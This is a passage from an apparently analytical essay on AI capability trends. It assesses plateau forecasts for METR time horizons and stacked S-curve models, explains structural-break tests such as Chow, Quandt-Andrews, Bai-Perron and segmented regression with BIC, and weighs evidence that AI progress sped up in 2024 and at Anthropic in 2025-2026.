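Claude Opus 4.5 alone doesn't refute the curve, since the ceiling lies well inside both of its intervals. Suite 1.1 also gave recent models longer horizons, by as much as 55% for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% to allow for that puts it at about 330 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart eleven days after the preprint, is at more than twice that level, though its interval still just reaches down to it. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, even the bottom of its interval was about 50% above the raised ceiling.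 Noise near the top of the task suite makes the exact multiples uncertain, but it can't reconcile these results with a plateau at three or four hours, or even at five and a half.

The fit was also extremely sensitive to a single model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the preprint. METR published Opus 4.5's horizon on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint came out. The original-suite figure was 289 minutes, with an error of about a factor of two. Adding it to the other 15 horizons and refitting the logistic, with horizons measured in minutes, moves the estimated ceiling from 3.6 hours to infinity. The fit keeps improving as the ceiling rises, until the logistic turns into an exponential that doubles about every 140 days.

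This instability is one of METR's reasons for not fitting logistic curves to its horizons. Kwa and colleagues did fit one in their original paper and found an inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues, whose data included only a few more models, found one in the past, so neither date deserves much weight.

The two-component model did no better. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then fell below it. An exponential that starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubles every 196 days reaches only 6.4 hours by that date. Mythos Preview had already passed that in May, when the lower end of its interval was 8.5 hours. The change of suite explains some of the difference, but both forecasts were too low, so the new measurements are evidence against METR's long-run growth rate as well as the plateau.

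Marcus also objected in May that the METR chart covers only software tasks. That limits what the horizons show about AI in general, but it doesn't support the plateau forecast, which was about the same horizons. METR's November update is broader. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and models do worse on tasks requiring judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those results show that performance on these tasks is low, but only repeated measurements could show whether it has stopped rising.

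### Plateaus called too early

The blogger Scott Alexander used the preprint as the leading example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, but argues that it is a mistake to assume it will do so around the time someone happens to be analysing it.

Alexander gives two earlier cases of forecasters predicting a leveling off too early. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates in some countries would soon flatten, but they kept falling at the same pace. Solar power forecasters expected each year that new installations would level off, but growth continued at its old rate. Both groups were right that a limit existed, but they had no good evidence of when it would start to matter, and they repeated the error for years as new data came in.

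These examples show that experts can call a plateau too early many times in a row, but not how often that happens, because Alexander picked famous failures. A fair count would also include trends that people extrapolated for too long. Alexander does mention some real plateaus. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit. South Korea's birth rate may also have flattened in 2025.

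Alexander asks anyone who forecasts an AI plateau to provide a model of the process behind it, covering things such as data-centre growth and the speed of algorithmic progress. An epidemiologist, for example, can predict when an epidemic will slow by estimating how fast the disease spreads and how many people are still susceptible. An engineer can calculate the top speed of a ramjet. In both cases the ceiling comes from knowledge of the process, and the curve is needed only to estimate the timing. For people without such a model, Alexander suggests assuming by default that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

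### Stacked S-curves

The idea behind the two-component model still holds, even though its dates were wrong. Airspeed records, for example, rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Each generation improved until it reached its limit, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising when nobody had enough economic reason to build the next generation.

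Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about such stacks, using the product of k logistic curves with the same growth rate and evenly spaced inflections. Before the first inflection, every component grows as e^x, so the product grows as e^(kx). The growth rate then falls by one each time a component levels off. With four components, it falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. After the last inflection, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

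The proof is sound, but the plateau follows from assuming a fixed number of components. The theorem also implies that growth slows each time a component levels off, so the curve on a log-scale chart should bend downwards long before the plateau. METR's trend has instead steepened, with shorter doubling times in fits that start later. S-curves can match that only if new components arrive along the way or later ones grow faster.

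The formula with base and reasoning components allows for new arrivals, because reasoning contributes nothing at first and then multiplies the horizon. A special case shows how smooth the result can be. Let the base component have ceiling K, and write u for e^(−r(t − m)), which shrinks over time. Suppose reasoning has the same early growth rate, eventually multiplies the horizon by 16, and has its inflection four doubling times after the base component's. The product is then

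K/(1 + u) × 16(1 + u)/(1 + 16u) = 16K/(1 + 16u)

The two components combine into a single logistic curve with 16 times the ceiling and an inflection four doubling times later, with no bump where one technology took over from the other. A third component of the same size, arriving on the same schedule, would multiply the ceiling by 16 again and delay the inflection further, and an endless series of them would produce a perfect exponential.

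If the second component arrives late, growth slows for a while. With an early doubling time of four months and a delay of one year, the horizon doubles about every seven months on average during the 28 months after the base component's inflection. An analyst who fitted a curve in that period could easily mistake the slowdown between two technologies for the final plateau.

Stacked S-curves can therefore look exponential for as long as new components arrive on time. Before the first component slows, horizon data can't show whether a second one is coming, because the curves with and without it start out as the same straight line, so the evidence has to come from research and engineering. Tools built around the models, such as code interpreters and software that verifies their output, are already a candidate for a third component. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to these tools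 and doubts that scaling the models themselves explains it. If he is right, progress in software continued because a new component arrived, and extrapolating it assumes that more will follow.

The components may also level off at different times in different fields. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A single curve for AI as a whole would average over these differences.

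### Counting AI systems instead of measuring them

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, stacked S-curves in another way, by adding them:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. Jin and colleagues fitted this curve to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The three waves had midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024, and ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave would fade around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. A separate fit to the cumulative number of AI papers also put the midpoint in late 2024. They inferred that a technological singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

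The counts can't support that inference, because they measure how many notable systems and papers people produce, and a few systems could improve greatly while the number of new ones falls. The close fit (an R-squared of 0.9996, against 0.945 for an exponential) is also weaker evidence than it looks. A cumulative total can never fall and smooths out most year-to-year variation, so a flexible curve will nearly always follow it closely.

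The 2024 midpoint lay beyond the end of the data. In 2023, the third wave had reached only 42% of its fitted ceiling, just short of the half that Debecker and Modis's rule requires. The published constants make it possible to check how stable that ceiling is, since Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from academia, from industry and from collaborations between the two. The table leaves out the starting value a₀:

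| Systems counted | Midpoint of current wave | Fitted number in 2023 | Ceiling, all waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 2017.6 | 261 | 346 |
| Industry | 2022.8 | 331 | 620 |
| Collaborations | 2021.7 | 175 | 289 |
| Sum of the three curves | | 768 | 1,255 |
| Total, fitted directly | 2024.5 | 771 | 1,743 |

The sum of the parts and the direct fit are within half a percent of each other in 2023, but their ceilings differ by 39%. All three parts pass their midpoints two to seven years before the total does. Between 2023 and 2040, the number of systems more than doubles in the direct fit but grows by only 62% in the sum of the parts.

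## Testing whether a trend has changed

Fits that start in different years give different doubling times, but measurement error would cause some difference even if the trend were steady. A break test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. For time horizons, the tests below apply to the logarithms, because exponential growth in minutes fails any test for a constant slope.

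### A date fixed in advance

The simplest test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, needs a candidate date that the analyst chose without looking at the data. It compares one line through the whole series with two separate lines, one on each side of the date. If RSS₀ is the sum of squared residuals for the single line and RSS₁ the sum for the two lines together, then

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/k] / [RSS₁/(n − m)]

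Here n is the number of points, k is the number of constants that may change (two for a line), and m is the total number of constants in the two-line fit (four). A large F means that the second line reduces the errors by more than adding two constants normally would.

Splitting the six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 at the start of 2024 puts the two GPT-4 versions on one side and the four 2025 models on the other. Fitting a separate line to each side cuts the sum of squared residuals by 87%, from 1.735 to 0.225, so the Chow test's F statistic is (1.510/2)/(0.225/2) = 6.7. But with so few points the 5% threshold is 19.0, and a steady trend would produce an F of 6.7 or more 13% of the time. Any two points lie exactly on a line, so the GPT-4 pair provides no information about scatter. A Chow test needs at least three models on each side to measure scatter on both, and many more to have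 a good chance of finding a break.

The test also assumes that the errors are independent and equally large before and after the date. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting, prefers the Wald test, which can allow for unequal errors. For the slope alone, it is

W = (b₂ − b₁)² / (se₁² + se₂²)

where b₁ and b₂ are the two slopes and se₁ and se₂ their standard errors. In a long series, a W above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. This version suits time horizons better, because METR's errors grow as models approach the ceiling of the task suite.

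### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date of the break in advance. Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to compute F for every possible date and take the largest. Analysts normally leave out dates in the first and last 15% of the series, because a break there would leave too few points to fit one of the two lines.

The largest of many F values needs a higher threshold than a single one. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so their combined false-alarm rate is harder to calculate, and for decades nobody had the right thresholds. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives a corrected table. With 15% left out at each end, the 5% threshold for W is 8.68 if one constant may change, compared with 3.84 for a fixed date.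 If two may change, it is 11.72 instead of 5.99. Dividing the last pair by two gives F thresholds of 5.9 and 3.0.

These thresholds are only a rough guide for AI trends. They assume that the explanatory variables don't trend, but in a trend fit the explanatory variable is time. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended the theory to series with trends. The thresholds also assume a long series. In Hansen's example, 52 years of quarterly US GDP data gave a largest W of 27 for a model with seven constants. The standard thresholds gave a p-value of 0.008, but a bootstrap gave 0.106, so the evidence for a break largely disappeared.

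The bootstrap is the safer choice for a short series. The analyst keeps the real dates and uses the scatter around the fitted line to generate at least 1,000 artificial series with no break. The analyst then runs the same search on each artificial series and records its largest W. The p-value is the share of these values that match or exceed the largest W from the real series. A plain bootstrap fails if the errors are correlated or their size changes over time. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps noisy periods noisy, worked well across many kinds of series where the standard thresholds did poorly.

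The best-fitting break date is also less certain than it appears on a chart. For the same GDP series, that date was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best-fitting date.

Leaving out the last 15% also excludes the period that people tracking AI care about most. Hansen describes a different test for recent changes, also developed by Andrews. It measures how badly the last few points fit the trend and compares that with the fit of every earlier block of the same length. If only 2% of earlier blocks fit as badly, the recent block is unusual. But twelve earlier models contain only ten blocks of three consecutive models, so the p-value can move only in steps of 10 percentage points.

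### Why a date chosen by eye overstates the evidence

Someone who sees a bend in early 2024 on a chart and runs a Chow test there has informally searched all the dates. The ordinary p-value assumes that the date was fixed before the data existed.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured this error. Economists had suggested several dates at which postwar growth in US output changed. Christiano fitted an unbroken trend to 158 quarters of data, generated 1,000 artificial series from it and looked for the most convincing break in each. With the ordinary threshold of F = 3.1, the test gave false alarms 98% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Keeping false alarms to 5% required a threshold of 10.2.

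The real series had its largest F, 6.14, at the start of 1950. The chance of so large a value is 0.3% according to the ordinary table, but Christiano found that it was over 40% after allowing for the search.

Limiting the search to a few plausible years lowers the false-alarm rate, but not enough. When Christiano searched only 1973 to 1978, the years after the first oil shock, the rate was still around 20%, even with thresholds corrected for the length of the series. The same problem can arise when an analyst tests only one date, if a colleague suggested that date after seeing the whole chart.

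Even when an analyst tests for a break at a known event, the choice of date may still come from the data. Hansen (1992) points out that economists regard the 1974 oil shock as a turning point because growth slowed afterwards, so they can't use ordinary theory to test whether it had an effect. The same is true of the release of the first reasoning model if people regard it as a turning point partly because AI scores rose faster afterwards. An analyst who had named that release in September 2024 could use the ordinary threshold on later results, but anyone who picks it now should use the thresholds for a search over break dates.

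### Several breaks

A series may have changed slope more than once. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) shows how to test for the number of breaks and estimate their dates. One approach is to find the strongest break, split the series there and test each part again, until no part shows a further break. After finding a second break, the analyst re-estimates the date of the first, because the original estimate fitted a single line to the side that contains the second break.

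A test for one break can miss two that offset each other. If growth speeds up for a year and then returns to its old rate, the lines before and after any single date may have similar slopes. Fitting both breaks at once avoids this, but it needs a lot of data. If twelve frontier models are split evenly into three segments, each line is fitted to only four models, and estimating its slope and level uses two of the four degrees of freedom.

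For forecasting, Hansen advises fitting the trend only to data from after the last break, since more elaborate rules seem to improve forecasts little. But if few models have come out since the break, including some older data can reduce the total error.

### Joined lines and BIC

The tests so far let the second line start at any level. Segmented regression makes the two lines meet:

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ)

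A piecewise linear trend has slope b before date τ and b + d after it. The analyst fits the trend for every possible τ, keeps the one with the smallest squared errors, and uses BIC to decide whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch AI's piecewise line, one of its eight curves, works this way.

The bend adds two constants, d and τ, so the bent trend has a lower BIC than the straight one when n ln(RSS₀/RSS₁) is greater than 2 ln n. For 12 models, that threshold is 4.97. Data with a straight trend exceed it about 10% of the time when the size of the scatter is known, according to a standard approximation for this kind of search, and more often when it is unknown. The false-alarm rate falls to 5% at about 25 models. For a short series, a lower BIC is therefore a reason to look closer, and a bootstrap of the same search gives a better idea of how strong the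 evidence is.

### A jump can look like a steeper slope

A one-time jump in level is especially likely to look like a change in slope when the fitted lines have to join. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year, with one release a month for three years, then jumps by 3 points once and continues at the old slope. Six months after the jump, a segmented fit that bends at the date of the jump shows, on average, an increase in slope of 7.2 points a year, so the rate of progress seems to have nearly doubled when it hasn't changed. The fitted line can't jump, so it becomes steeper after the bend to get closer to the new points.

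The false increase in slope shrinks with more data. After a year it is 3.0 points a year, whereas a real increase of 7 points a year would still be 7. Adding a constant for a jump at τ and testing the change in slope separately is quicker than waiting for more data.

Christiano's regression, like a Chow test on a line, lets both the level and the slope change, so a significant F-statistic can come from a jump in level, a change in slope, or both. Only a test of the slope alone supports a claim that progress has become faster. That test needs more data because some of the information in the data is used to estimate the jump.

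### A gradual acceleration can look like a single break

Suppose instead that the slope of the index rises steadily from 8 to 15 points a year over four years. The closest pair of joined lines has slopes of 9.75 and 13.25, meets at the two-year mark, and stays within 0.6 points of the true curve. If single releases scatter around the curve by about 2 points, nobody will see the difference between the lines and the curve. A test for a bend at the two-year mark would reject the single straight line about 94% of the time, even though the slope did not change abruptly then.

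According to *Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, the largest-F test also rejects the null hypothesis when the relationship changes slowly. A significant result is therefore evidence against a constant slope, but not for a particular date or cause. Even if a model came out in the month where F is largest, the test doesn't show that the model caused the acceleration.

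Two years after the end of the data, the steadily accelerating curve's forecast is 7.6 points above the extended broken line's, a gap of almost a year of progress at the old rate. To choose between them, an analyst has to compare both curves directly, for example with a holdout test. With four years of such data, the two will often perform almost equally well.

### Trends whose shocks are permanent

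The tests above treat each model's distance from the line as temporary. If shocks are permanent, some stretches look steeper than others even though the average growth rate never changes. Christiano's largest F statistic was 6.14. The chance of a value that high was over 40% if output returned to its trend and about 70% if shocks were permanent.

Testing for permanent shocks first doesn't solve the problem. An undetected break makes temporary shocks look permanent, so each test needs the answer to the other. Perron and Yabu developed a method that works in both cases, which *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* describes. It has three steps:

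1. Estimate α, the fraction of a shock that is still there one period later. If the estimate is very close to 1, set it to exactly 1.
2. Replace each value yₜ with yₜ − αyₜ₋₁, and transform the trend terms in the same way. If α is 1, this leaves the change from one period to the next.
3. Test for a break in the transformed data. If the date is unknown, combine the W values from all N candidate dates as ln[(1/N) Σ e^(W/2)], instead of taking only the largest.

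With this method, the false-alarm rate is about the same whether shocks are temporary or permanent. *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend* (Kejriwal and Perron) extends the method to several breaks by testing for one additional break at a time.

The method needs a regularly spaced series that is long enough to estimate α, which frontier AI data rarely provide. But the same reasoning shows how much data is needed when shocks are permanent. If these shocks have a typical size of K per year, the growth rate estimated from T years of data has a standard error of K/√T. For the six models, K was 1.38 doublings. The growth rates behind METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days differ by 1.31 doublings a year. Confirming a change of that size would take over four years of data after the break, even if the old rate were known exactly. If half of the estimated K is measurement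 error, it would take about 13 months.

### How long it takes to detect a change

Detecting a change in trend takes much less time if deviations from the trend are temporary, but still longer than many commentators assume. Suppose the slope of the earlier index increases from 8 points a year to 15 on a known date. Releases come about once a month and scatter around the trend by 2 points. The old slope is known from a long history, and the errors are independent. The new line may start at any level, so that a jump in level isn't mistaken for a change in slope.

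The standard error of the new slope is 2/√Σ(x − x̄)², with the release dates x in years. Six releases spread evenly from the start to the end of half a year are 0.1 years apart. The sum is then 0.175 and the standard error 4.8 points a year. For twelve releases spread over a full year, the sum is 1.18 and the standard error 1.8. (Releases exactly one month apart cover slightly less time and give 5.7 and 2.0.)

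The table gives the typical 95% interval for the new slope, and the chance that a 5% test detects the change, for this acceleration and for a plateau:

| | After 6 releases | After 12 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the new slope | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Slope rises to 15: typical interval | 5.6 to 24.4 | 11.4 to 18.6 |
| Chance of detecting the rise | 31% | 97% |
| Slope falls to 0: typical interval | −9.4 to 9.4 | −3.6 to 3.6 |
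| Chance of detecting the fall | 39% | 99% |

At six months, the interval for the accelerated slope still includes the old value of 8 points a year, so the change can't be confirmed until the one-year mark, when it is clear. The plateau is also clear at a year but not at six months, because it lowers the slope by 8 points a year, which is about as large a change as the acceleration's increase of 7.

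But even a year of data can't show that growth has stopped rather than slowed, because the last interval also includes a slope of 3 points a year. Narrowing the interval to one point either side of zero would take about 30 months.

A test for a plateau should include every major release, whether or not it sets a record. A series of only record-setting models gets no new points after progress stops, except when a model scores high by chance. Even if the index levelled off completely, chance alone would raise the record by about two points in the first year.

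Detecting a change takes longer when its date is unknown. Six months after the change, the analyst has 36 old monthly releases and six new ones, so the true date falls 86% of the way through the series. A search that leaves out the last 15% does not test that date. Correlated errors delay detection further. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors could raise the one-year standard error to as much as 3.2, which would make a rise of 7 points barely detectable.

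If there was no jump, making the lines meet speeds up detection. With exactly monthly releases and three years of history, the standard error of the change at six months falls from 5.7 to 3.2, and the chance of detecting the change rises from 23% to 58%. But the 3-point jump would produce the same apparent acceleration.

Four times as many releases per month would shorten the wait by only about 37%, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the window length raised to the power 1.5.

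### Epoch AI's simulations

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, reports much faster detection in simulations. In these, the capability of AI models suddenly began to grow faster, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. The example settings had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The method estimated capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, fitted a line with one break to the frontier models, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was above a threshold.

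With moderate noise, it detected a doubled slope within two to three months when all new models shared the acceleration, and took longer when only a quarter of them did. The difference from the one-year wait above comes mostly from the assumptions. The simulation had a new model about every six days, and in the example settings its noise equaled about one month of progress. In the monthly example, the scatter of 2 points equals three months of progress at the old rate.

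Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Increasing it eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long, close to the factor of 4 given by the standard-error formula (8^(2/3)). The size of the acceleration made little difference, although by the same formula a quadrupled slope should be detectable in about half the time it takes to detect a doubled one. The detection times are therefore best read as rough estimates. The settings in the paper's main text and appendix also differ. For example, the share of models that accelerate in the narrow scenario is 25% in one and 10% in the other.

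The method's speed came with many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. A slope-ratio threshold doesn't account for uncertainty in the new slope. In the monthly example, the slope fitted to three releases has a standard error of 17 points a year, so even if the trend hadn't changed, the fitted slope would be more than double the old one about a third of the time.

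A false-alarm rate of 38% makes a single alarm weak evidence. If a real acceleration had a prior probability of 10% and the method detected every one, only 23% of alarms would be real. The paper likewise recommends the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. Epoch AI's summary of the work adds that real accelerations may be more continuous than the simulated ones, each of which began on a single date.

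Rerunning any of these tests after every new model also produces more false alarms, because each run is another chance to exceed the threshold. Analysts who monitor progress should set test dates in advance or use a sequential test, which has a higher threshold to account for repeated testing.

The minimum data in this table are rules of thumb for fitting straight lines:

| Test | Question it answers | Minimum data | Main failure |
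|---|---|---|---|
| Chow | Did the trend change on this date? | 3 models on each side, preferably 10 | Someone chose the date after seeing the data |
| Largest F (Quandt–Andrews) | Did it change on any date? | About 20 models | False alarms in short series; weak near the end |
| End-of-sample test | Do the newest models fit the old trend? | About 20 earlier blocks | Too few blocks for a small p-value |
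| Bai–Perron | How many changes were there, and when? | About 10 models per segment | Too few models between breaks |
| Segmented regression with BIC | Is a bend worth its extra constants? | About 25 models | A jump passes for a steeper slope |
| Perron–Yabu | Did the trend change, even if shocks may be permanent? | Several dozen evenly spaced values | Frontier series are too short and irregular |
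| Slope-ratio threshold | Is there a possible acceleration to investigate? | A few months of frequent releases | False alarms in 14% to 54% of simulations |

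## Did AI progress speed up in 2024 and again in 2025–2026?

Analysts have proposed two recent speed-ups in AI progress. In 2024 the best public scores began to rise almost twice as fast as before. The evidence for this speed-up is good, though its date and cause are less certain. From late 2025 Anthropic's models also seem to have improved twice as fast as before. The evidence for this second speed-up is fairly strong for Anthropic but weak for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic has kept most of the data on the causes secret.

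### A bend in the ECI in 2024

Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the ECI of the best model at each date. Its data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. The best-fitting of 5,000 candidate break dates was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as fast. At the launch ratio of five points per doubling, these slopes correspond to a time horizon that doubled every 219 days before the break and every 118 days after it.

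Adding a bend to the trend line lowers AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two joined lines had a lower AIC than the single line in 90% of the samples and a lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date.

The slope before the break is the weak part of this estimate. Only six of the 17 records come before April 2024, and three of those (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG) date from the same seven weeks. Those three are also poorly measured, with Gopher's interval running from 82 to 110. Without them, the same fit gives 4.5 points a year before the break and 16.0 after it, a speed-up of 3.6 times. The later slope hardly changes, so we know the recent pace much better than the size of the speed-up.

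Epoch AI didn't compare the bend with a smooth acceleration. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 records does about as well once AIC includes the correction for small samples:

| Curve | AIC | AIC with correction | Forecast for 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.6 | 161 |
| Two joined lines | 43.6 | 49.1 | 169 |
| Quadratic | 46.1 | 49.4 | 171 |

The forecasts are a better test than AIC because we can now check them against a score from after the data ends. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The straight line's forecast was 13 points too low, more than a year of progress at that line's slope. The joined lines were off by 5 points and the quadratic by 3. This comparison is approximate because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds models, and one model isn't enough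 to choose between the two better curves. But it is strong evidence against a constant pace since 2021.

### Could one artefact bend both series?

Epoch AI also found a break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, after which growth was 40% faster and each doubling took 29% less time. Epoch AI calls this consistent with the break in the ECI. The size is consistent, because a 1.4-fold speedup lies within the ECI's range of 1.3 to 3.1. The dates agree less well, because October 2024 is later than the ECI's 90% range for the date of its break.

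Two series that bend in the same year are independent evidence of a change only if the same measurement artefact didn't bend both. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in the relation between human time and difficulty, and this could have steepened METR's trend around 2024. It can't have bent the ECI, because the ECI doesn't use human times. Likewise, a flaw in the ECI's S-shaped formula can't have bent METR's horizons.

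Both series are weighted toward tasks with answers that a computer can check. Performance on other tasks can be very different. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If companies began to train much harder on checkable tasks in 2024, both series would bend upward even if other abilities kept improving at their old pace. The gain would be real but narrower than "AI progress" suggests. WeirdML, on which a single line forecast best, is slight evidence for this narrower reading.

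### Were reasoning models the cause?

Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting break date. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all set records between those dates, and none of them is a reasoning model. The older form of reinforcement learning, which uses human ratings to make models helpful and obedient, can't explain the change either, because companies had already used it for years.

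The break date is estimated too imprecisely to give this objection much weight. Fixing the break at the day of o1-preview's release changes the slopes to 9.1 and 16.8, again a speed-up of 1.85 times, and raises AIC by only 2.4. A jump in level when reasoning models arrived would also tend to make the estimated break earlier, because joined lines can reach a higher level only by steepening sooner.

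Better evidence comes from splitting the frontier by company. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued that the 2024 speed-up was really a speed-up at OpenAI, with nothing similar at Anthropic that year. Epoch AI's scores bear this out:

- OpenAI's best score rose by 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024, then by 15 points a year up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.
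- Anthropic's best score rose by 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by 14 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

We'd expect this pattern if reasoning models caused the break, because OpenAI released them before Anthropic did. Each of these rates depends on two models, and the early scores are rough (Claude 2's interval runs from 106 to 125). Still, the contrast is large enough that reasoning models are the most likely main cause.

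The split also shows how a frontier series can steepen without any company speeding up. Suppose company A scores 130 and gains 8 points a year, while company B scores 125 and gains 15. B overtakes A after about nine months, and the frontier's slope rises from 8 to 15 points a year, though neither company has changed pace. Todd describes the same effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share grew, total revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026.

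### Claude Mythos Preview, one model far above the line

The argument about a newer break began in April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (a technical report released with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic fitted trends to the AECI, its own version of the ECI. Because the AECI includes internal benchmarks, its scores are not comparable with public ECI scores, though comparing ratios between slopes is safer.

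With a break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The ratio more than doubles because the rise is fitted over a much shorter period. Only 61 days separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the slope between them by about 6 points a year. The 4.3 ratio is therefore almost no evidence about the pace of the following year.

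Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which offered a partial check. Anthropic had fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the usual error.

In April 2026 the data fitted a one-off jump about as well as a faster trend. The more obvious reading was a one-off jump, in which Anthropic had built a larger kind of model while its Opus line progressed as before. The Opus 4.7 result couldn't show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later work, because the two models came only nine days apart, too close for Mythos Preview to have helped with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't directly affect the slope of the frontier.

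### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provided much better evidence. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they had access to internal benchmark scores and data on training compute and usage, and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

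METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The wider range is sensible because the 95% interval doesn't cover the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternative choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because other companies tune theirs more closely to benchmarks.

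Neither METR nor Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was looking to confirm a view they already held. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, as thezvi points out, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### What the unreleased models add

The estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 by METR. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models.

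The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, but the extra models are more useful for determining what kind of break occurred. If the old slope was 15 points a year and the new one is 29, a level shift and a change of slope lead to scores 7 points apart six months after Mythos Preview. Two or three models are enough to reveal a gap that large. The scores of METR's unreleased models kept moving further above the old line, so a jump alone no longer fits the data.

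A jump combined with a smaller change of slope still fits the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched quite well. When the change of slope was delayed by ten weeks, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one. Joined lines overstate the change of slope in such cases because they turn any jump into extra slope. dprkay guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

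The reassurance from Opus 4.7 in April lasted only a few months, because the Opus models have since left their old trend line too. dprkay's fit without the Mythos models puts their recent slope at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. This can't continue for long, because Opus would overtake the larger models. The faster slope may be a one-time catch-up that occurred because Anthropic now trains Opus models on the output of Mythos models.

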